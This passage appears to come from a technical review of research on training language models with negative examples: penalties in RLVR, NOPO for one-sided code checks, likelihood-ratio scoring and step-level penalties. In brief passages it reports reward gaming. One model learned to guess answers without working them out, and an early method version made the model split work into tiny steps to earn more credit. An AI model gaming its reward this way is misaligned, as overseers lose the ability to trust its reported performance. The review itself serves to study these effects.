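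Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison with a larger set of mathematics problems and 300 training steps. The results of penalties alone varied by model:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models in the original study, improved, but less than with both signals. Its Pass@32 only matched DAPO's.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse.
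- Qwen3-8B-Base, a general pretrained model, made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to training that repeatedly moves probability away from likely tokens, which eventually makes irrelevant tokens more common. So the halt in updates doesn't protect a model that keeps making mistakes. Training with rewards alone also failed on two of the three models. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out.

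Weak rewards combined with full penalties did better. In the same study, Weighted-REINFORCE beat DAPO by about one point on all three models, averaged over five reasoning tests. Of the ratios Tang and colleagues tried, rewards at half the strength of the penalties worked best. The original method set rewards at only 0.1 times the penalties, a ratio they didn't test.

They also found that penalties can undermine on-policy training. To save time, RLVR uses one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities. Penalizing wrong answers widened this gap, and stronger penalties widened it further. As the gap grows, the samples represent the model in training less accurately, so how often a response is sampled limits its penalty less reliably.

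Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *NGRPO*, saw training collapse even with the weighted combination. The number of problems the model solved on every attempt fell sharply while wrong responses surged, and the risk of collapse grew with the strength of the penalties relative to the rewards. They attribute the collapse to groups of attempts that are all wrong, which fits the argument that penalties on such groups mostly add noise. In their successful rerun, the method solved 15 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 16 for GRPO. Zhu and colleagues had found 17 for the method and 15 for GRPO.

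Their fix keeps the all-wrong groups but treats each group as if it included an extra attempt with a perfect score. In an all-wrong group of eight, each attempt gets a weight of about −0.35 instead of −1. Tighter clipping further limits the penalties. This version solved 18 of the AIME problems and had higher Pass@1 than the weighted combination on AIME and MATH. It still rewards correct answers, so these results don't show that the same fix would stabilize penalties used alone.

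Long tasks raise another difficulty because an attempt can fail after many sound steps. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which covers training models that use tools, observes that penalizing a whole failed attempt also penalizes its useful steps. When a model makes several attempts at the same problem, rewards for the successes can partly cancel the penalties on steps they share with the failures. Training only on failures removes those offsetting rewards.

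### Checks that can reject but not approve

In all of these experiments, the checker had access to the right answer. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, study checks that can show that a solution is wrong but not that it is right. Programming problems, for instance, often come with a few public tests. A program that fails one is wrong, but a program that passes them all may still be wrong. On the TACO benchmark, 64.5% of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests failed the full set, compared with 20.7% on CodeContests.

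Their method, negative-only policy optimization (NOPO), applies the NPO loss to rejected attempts and multiplies it by the share of attempts in the same group that passed:

L = (c/G) · (1/G) Σ L_NPO(yᵢ), summed over the rejected attempts

where c of the G attempts passed. (They used 16 attempts per problem.) When all attempts fail, c is zero and the group has no effect. If a share f of the attempts fails, the total weight is proportional to f(1 − f), which is largest when half fail. No passing program enters the loss as an example to imitate, but the number of passing programs determines how hard to push.

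The table shows Pass@k on CodeContests for Qwen3-4B, scored with the full set of tests.

| Training | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

With 512 attempts, the NOPO model solved 160 of the 239 problems, including 120 of the 122 that the original model had solved. This is better evidence of a wider range of solvable problems than the MATH results, where penalties alone left Pass@256 unchanged. But NOPO barely improved first-attempt accuracy, where GRPO beat it by ten points. NOPO is therefore better suited to users who can generate and thoroughly test many programs than to those who need one good answer.

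The table reports results on the same problems these models trained on, although training used only the public tests. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested the CodeContests models on three other programming benchmarks. Average Pass@16 rose from 23.7 to 29.5 with NOPO and stayed about the same with GRPO, at 23.3.

In a separate comparison, NOPO's improvement over plain NSR came from weighting the groups. After training on TACO, the average Pass@16 on three other benchmarks was 38.7 with plain NSR, 38.5 with the NPO loss alone and 41.4 with full NOPO, compared with 32.8 for the untrained model. The fading weight of the NPO loss therefore added nothing to NSR, presumably because fresh sampling already makes the push against wrong answers fade.

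Penalizing only failures doesn't by itself stop training from favoring wrong programs that pass the public tests. Every program either passes or fails these tests, so lowering the probability of failures raises the total probability of passing programs, including wrong ones. Even so, the share of wrong programs among those that passed fell from 20.7% to 16.6% after NOPO training on CodeContests, while GRPO increased it. Since plain rewards and penalties change the model in the same direction on average, the difference probably comes from how each method weights groups and individual samples.

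NOPO also needs a check that catches most failures. Qwen3-4B reviewed its own solutions to a set of olympiad problems. Of the solutions it rejected, 96% were wrong, but it caught only 12.5% of all the wrong solutions. On these problems, NOPO beat GRPO by less than one point with Qwen3-4B and lost by half a point with Qwen3-8B.

Neither the bounded loss nor the group weighting made long training safe. Xu and colleagues limited training to 150 steps and monitored the entropy of every method that relied mainly on penalties. When it began to diverge, they went back to the last model saved before then.

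## Which negative examples teach the most

Negative sample reinforcement gives every wrong answer the same penalty, whether it contains one small slip or is nonsense. In 1970, Patrick Winston proposed that a program learns a concept best from near-misses, examples that only just fail to qualify. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) tested this idea on language models.

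### One model of right answers and one of wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on multiple-choice questions. One copy learns to write the correct answers and the other learns to write wrong ones, both by ordinary likelihood training. To answer a new question q, their method, Likra, scores each option a by a likelihood ratio and picks the highest:

score(a) = log p₊(a|q) − log p₋(a|q)

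Suppose the question is which substance is a compound, and the first copy gives "table salt" a probability of 0.04 and "salt water" 0.05. Used alone, the first copy would choose "salt water", which is wrong. If the second copy gives them 0.02 and 0.10, the ratios of the first copy's probabilities to the second's are 2 and 0.5, so "table salt" scores higher. If both copies had learned their distributions perfectly, the score would equal the log-odds that the option is right, plus a constant for each question.

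This design separates the effects of the two kinds of example. In DPO, good and bad responses come in pairs and change the same parameters, but here the researchers could vary the number of each independently. The training never lowers a likelihood, so the negative copy can't collapse the way a model does under GA.

The training set for ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, had 6,615 questions, each paired with one randomly chosen wrong option for the negative copy. The table shows test accuracy.

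| Model and test | Before | Correct answers only | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0% | 66.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2% | 54.9% | 73.2% |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2% | 84.7% | 96.3% |

Most of the improvement came when the number of negative examples rose from 64 to 128, which took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points on ARC. In ordinary fine-tuning, doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average.

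The last column also uses positive examples, so Hamdan and Yuret tested negatives alone by replacing the positive copy with the original, untrained model. The learning curve had the same jump and still ended well above fine-tuning on correct answers.

They argue that a model can't learn the facts it needs for other questions from a few hundred wrong answers, so it must already have known them. That is reasonable, but the negative copy might also learn how wrong options tend to be worded. The risk is greatest on HellaSwag, where a language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. A copy trained on those wrong endings could score well by recognizing machine-written text.

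Hamdan and Yuret trained the negative copy on three kinds of wrong answer: another option for the same question (a near-miss), a wrong answer to a different science question, and text from an unrelated test. More plausible answers worked better, but even unrelated text brought accuracy on ARC to about 70%. One likely reason is that a copy trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question, so its score reflects only how common a phrase is. Subtracting that score removes the advantage of familiar phrases. The 11-point difference between unrelated text and near-misses is therefore a better estimate of what near-misses add than the full gain over the original model.

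Near-misses also changed the model in a more useful way than correct answers did. The copy trained on correct answers hardly lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers assigned a much higher likelihood to new plausible errors and a lower likelihood to correct answers, although it had never seen a correct answer during fine-tuning.

The main limitation is that two copies can score answers but can't easily write them. Near-misses are riskier in a single model that writes its own answers. Razin and colleagues found that penalizing a response does the most damage to responses the model represents as similar. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that a preferred answer is especially likely to lose probability when it differs from the rejected one by only a few tokens. So the most informative negative examples are also the most likely to lower the probability of the right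 answer.

### Generating plausible mistakes

Most wrong solutions that a model produces by chance are not near-misses. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, train a separate model to write convincing wrong solutions to mathematics problems:

1. A reward model learns to score solutions from pairs of correct and incorrect ones.
2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trains with GRPO on a reversed reward. A wrong answer in the proper format earns 1 point plus bonuses for a high reward-model score and for reasoning that a language-model judge finds coherent. A right answer earns only the judge's bonus, and a badly formatted one earns −1.
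3. The target model then trains with DPO. Its own correct solutions are the preferred responses, and the generated wrong solutions are the rejected ones.

Because of the format rule, the generator can't be wrong simply by leaving out its answer. The third step needs correct solutions, so the method isn't negative-only.

The researchers applied it to three models already trained with reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics. The table shows averages over seven tests, recalculated because the paper divides the sum of the seven scores by eight.

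| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| RL, then imitation of wrong solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| RL, then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| RL, then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Plausible mistakes worked better as negative examples than ordinary ones on all three models, but they improved on RL by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03% doesn't follow from these results. On each model, scores fell on two or three of the seven tests, so the improvement over RL could be due to chance.

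A second experiment, on Qwen2.5-7B without prior RL, better isolates the effect of plausibility. The average on five mathematics tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5 with the full method but fell to 32.3 when the generator's reward left out the reward model's score. When the generator's solutions no longer had to be wrong, the average dropped to 27.0, probably because DPO was then penalizing many correct solutions.

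Di and colleagues also report that their generated solutions score almost as highly as correct ones, but those scores come from the reward model used to train the generator. Some of these solutions may exploit that model's errors and be less convincing to people or other models.

### Imitating wrong solutions

In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a model improved when it learned to imitate wrong solutions, which suggests that such solutions are not bad throughout. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on either 19,000 long solutions with correct final answers or 19,000 with wrong ones, using the same problems for both.

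| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Wrong solutions | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Correct solutions | 52.8 | 39.4 |

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions produced roughly three quarters of the gain, though the baseline is imperfect because the fine-tuning started from the base model and not the Instruct version. These runs used only responses with wrong answers and trained the model to imitate them. The labels served only to select the data, so the model got no signal about what to avoid.

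Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, report an even smaller gap. Across several models, training on wrong solutions produced 94.7% as much improvement in mathematics as training on correct ones. It also raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on the training problems from 13.1% to 34.6%, so the model can't have been mostly memorizing the errors. They conclude that such training mainly teaches habits of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct solutions written by people.

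The smaller gap may be partly due to how Yu and colleagues built their data. They sorted 48,000 attempts at 3,000 problems by correctness without matching the problems across the two sets, so the wrong set probably contained more attempts at hard problems. The benefit also seems to depend on what the model has yet to learn. In Di and colleagues' experiments, all three models had learned to reason through RL, and imitating wrong solutions then made them worse.

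### Good steps inside a bad solution

These results create a problem for any method that penalizes whole responses, because a penalty on a wrong solution also pushes down whatever made it worth imitating. Consider a shirt that costs $40, reduced by 25% before a 10% tax. A model works out the change from $50:

1. The discount is 25% of 40, which is 10.
2. The reduced price is 40 − 10 = 30.
3. The tax is 10% of 30, which is 3.
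4. The total is 30 + 3 = 34.
5. The change is 50 − 34 = 16.

Only step 4 is wrong. Step 5 subtracts correctly from a wrong total. A checker that sees the final answer rejects all five steps.

In this example, each step is a choice between a right and a wrong version, and the model gets step 4 right half the time. The table shows its chance of getting the first four steps right, before and after one GA step of size 1.

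| Chance of getting each of steps 1–3 right | Before | All steps penalized | Only step 4 penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 13% | 25% |
| 95% | 43% | 62% | 63% |

A uniform penalty does more harm than good when the model is unsure of the early steps. GA moves a choice of probability p by 1 − p, so the penalty barely changes early steps the model is confident in and does the most harm to good steps the model has only begun to learn.

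Sampling many attempts offsets this damage, because other failed attempts go wrong at step 1 and push in the opposite direction. A fixed collection of bad responses may contain too few of these failures to offset the damage.

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 88% of 3,000 wrong solutions had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. On 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, a model failed all 32 attempts but solved the problem when it continued from the correct opening of one of those failures. Part of that success may come from the extra attempts, since the model got 32 tries from each opening.

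### Penalizing only the faulty part

Token-selective unlearning penalizes only some words, but a reasoning error is harder to locate than a name. The methods below all need more than a label marking the whole response as bad, and they all train on good examples too.

Liu and colleagues use a process reward model, which scores individual steps, to find the first error. Each token before that error gets partial credit of 0.5, while a correct solution gets 1 throughout and everything else gets 0. The method then subtracts the group's average. Yang and colleagues instead multiply the penalty on correct steps by an adjustable factor, which can be negative to reward them. In the shirt example, suppose half the attempts are right, all the wrong ones look like this one, and the steps are equally long. The training weights are then:

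| Step | Uniform penalty | Yang and colleagues, factor 0.5 | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 (correct) | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| 4 (wrong) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 5 (builds on the error) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.65 |

For models that already reason well, Liu and colleagues raise any negative weight on the correct opening to zero. If every attempt fails, the uniform weights are all zero, but their method still gives the opening a weight of +0.20 and the rest −0.30. Across three models, its average score on eight mathematics tests was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO's.

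An early version unintentionally taught the model to split its work into many tiny steps, which put more text before the first error and so earned more credit. Withholding credit from the last part of that text greatly reduced the splitting.

Yang and colleagues' method can also protect correct steps that come after an error, which matters when models check their own work. In one of their examples, a model adding the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200 first gets 2,093 because of an addition error, then finds the correct sum, 2,107, by adding the terms one by one, but finally returns to 2,093. Penalizing everything after the first error would discourage the successful check. Their method averaged 68.5 on four mathematics and coding tests, compared with 67.4 for a uniform penalty.

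Models disagree about which steps in a wrong solution are correct, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 55% of the text in the wrong solutions as part of correct steps, a process reward model labeled 32%, and the two agreed on only 22%. Training on any of these labels still beat the uniform penalty on the AIME tests.

The best token to penalize may not be the one a person would mark as the error. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, sampled 64 continuations from every token of wrong solutions to find the point after which the model almost never reached the right answer. This critical token differed from the human-marked error in 65% of solutions to easier problems and 87% of solutions to harder ones. In one case it was the word "owed", where "paid" would often have led to the right answer. Because so much sampling takes a lot of compute, they estimate which tokens are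 critical by comparing a model trained on correct solutions with one trained on wrong ones, much as Likra compares whole answers. Their version of DPO then concentrates the penalty on those tokens.

*Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes a simpler approach, Step-DPO, which contrasts the first wrong step with a correct step that follows the same earlier steps. *Step-Controlled DPO* (2024) also limits the comparison to the later steps, where errors are more likely.

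Written criticism can also be used to locate a fault. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons to Reject?*, compute the probability of each token in a flawed response twice, once with the real criticism in the prompt and once with false praise. Tokens that are much more probable with the criticism get an unlikelihood loss, and the rest get ordinary likelihood training. Training on 1,317 judged responses raised Llama 2 13B's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 1.9% to 61.1%, while the best alternative way of using the same judgments reached 10.2%. The likelihood term uses the sound parts of bad responses as positive examples, and the training set also included satisfactory responses.
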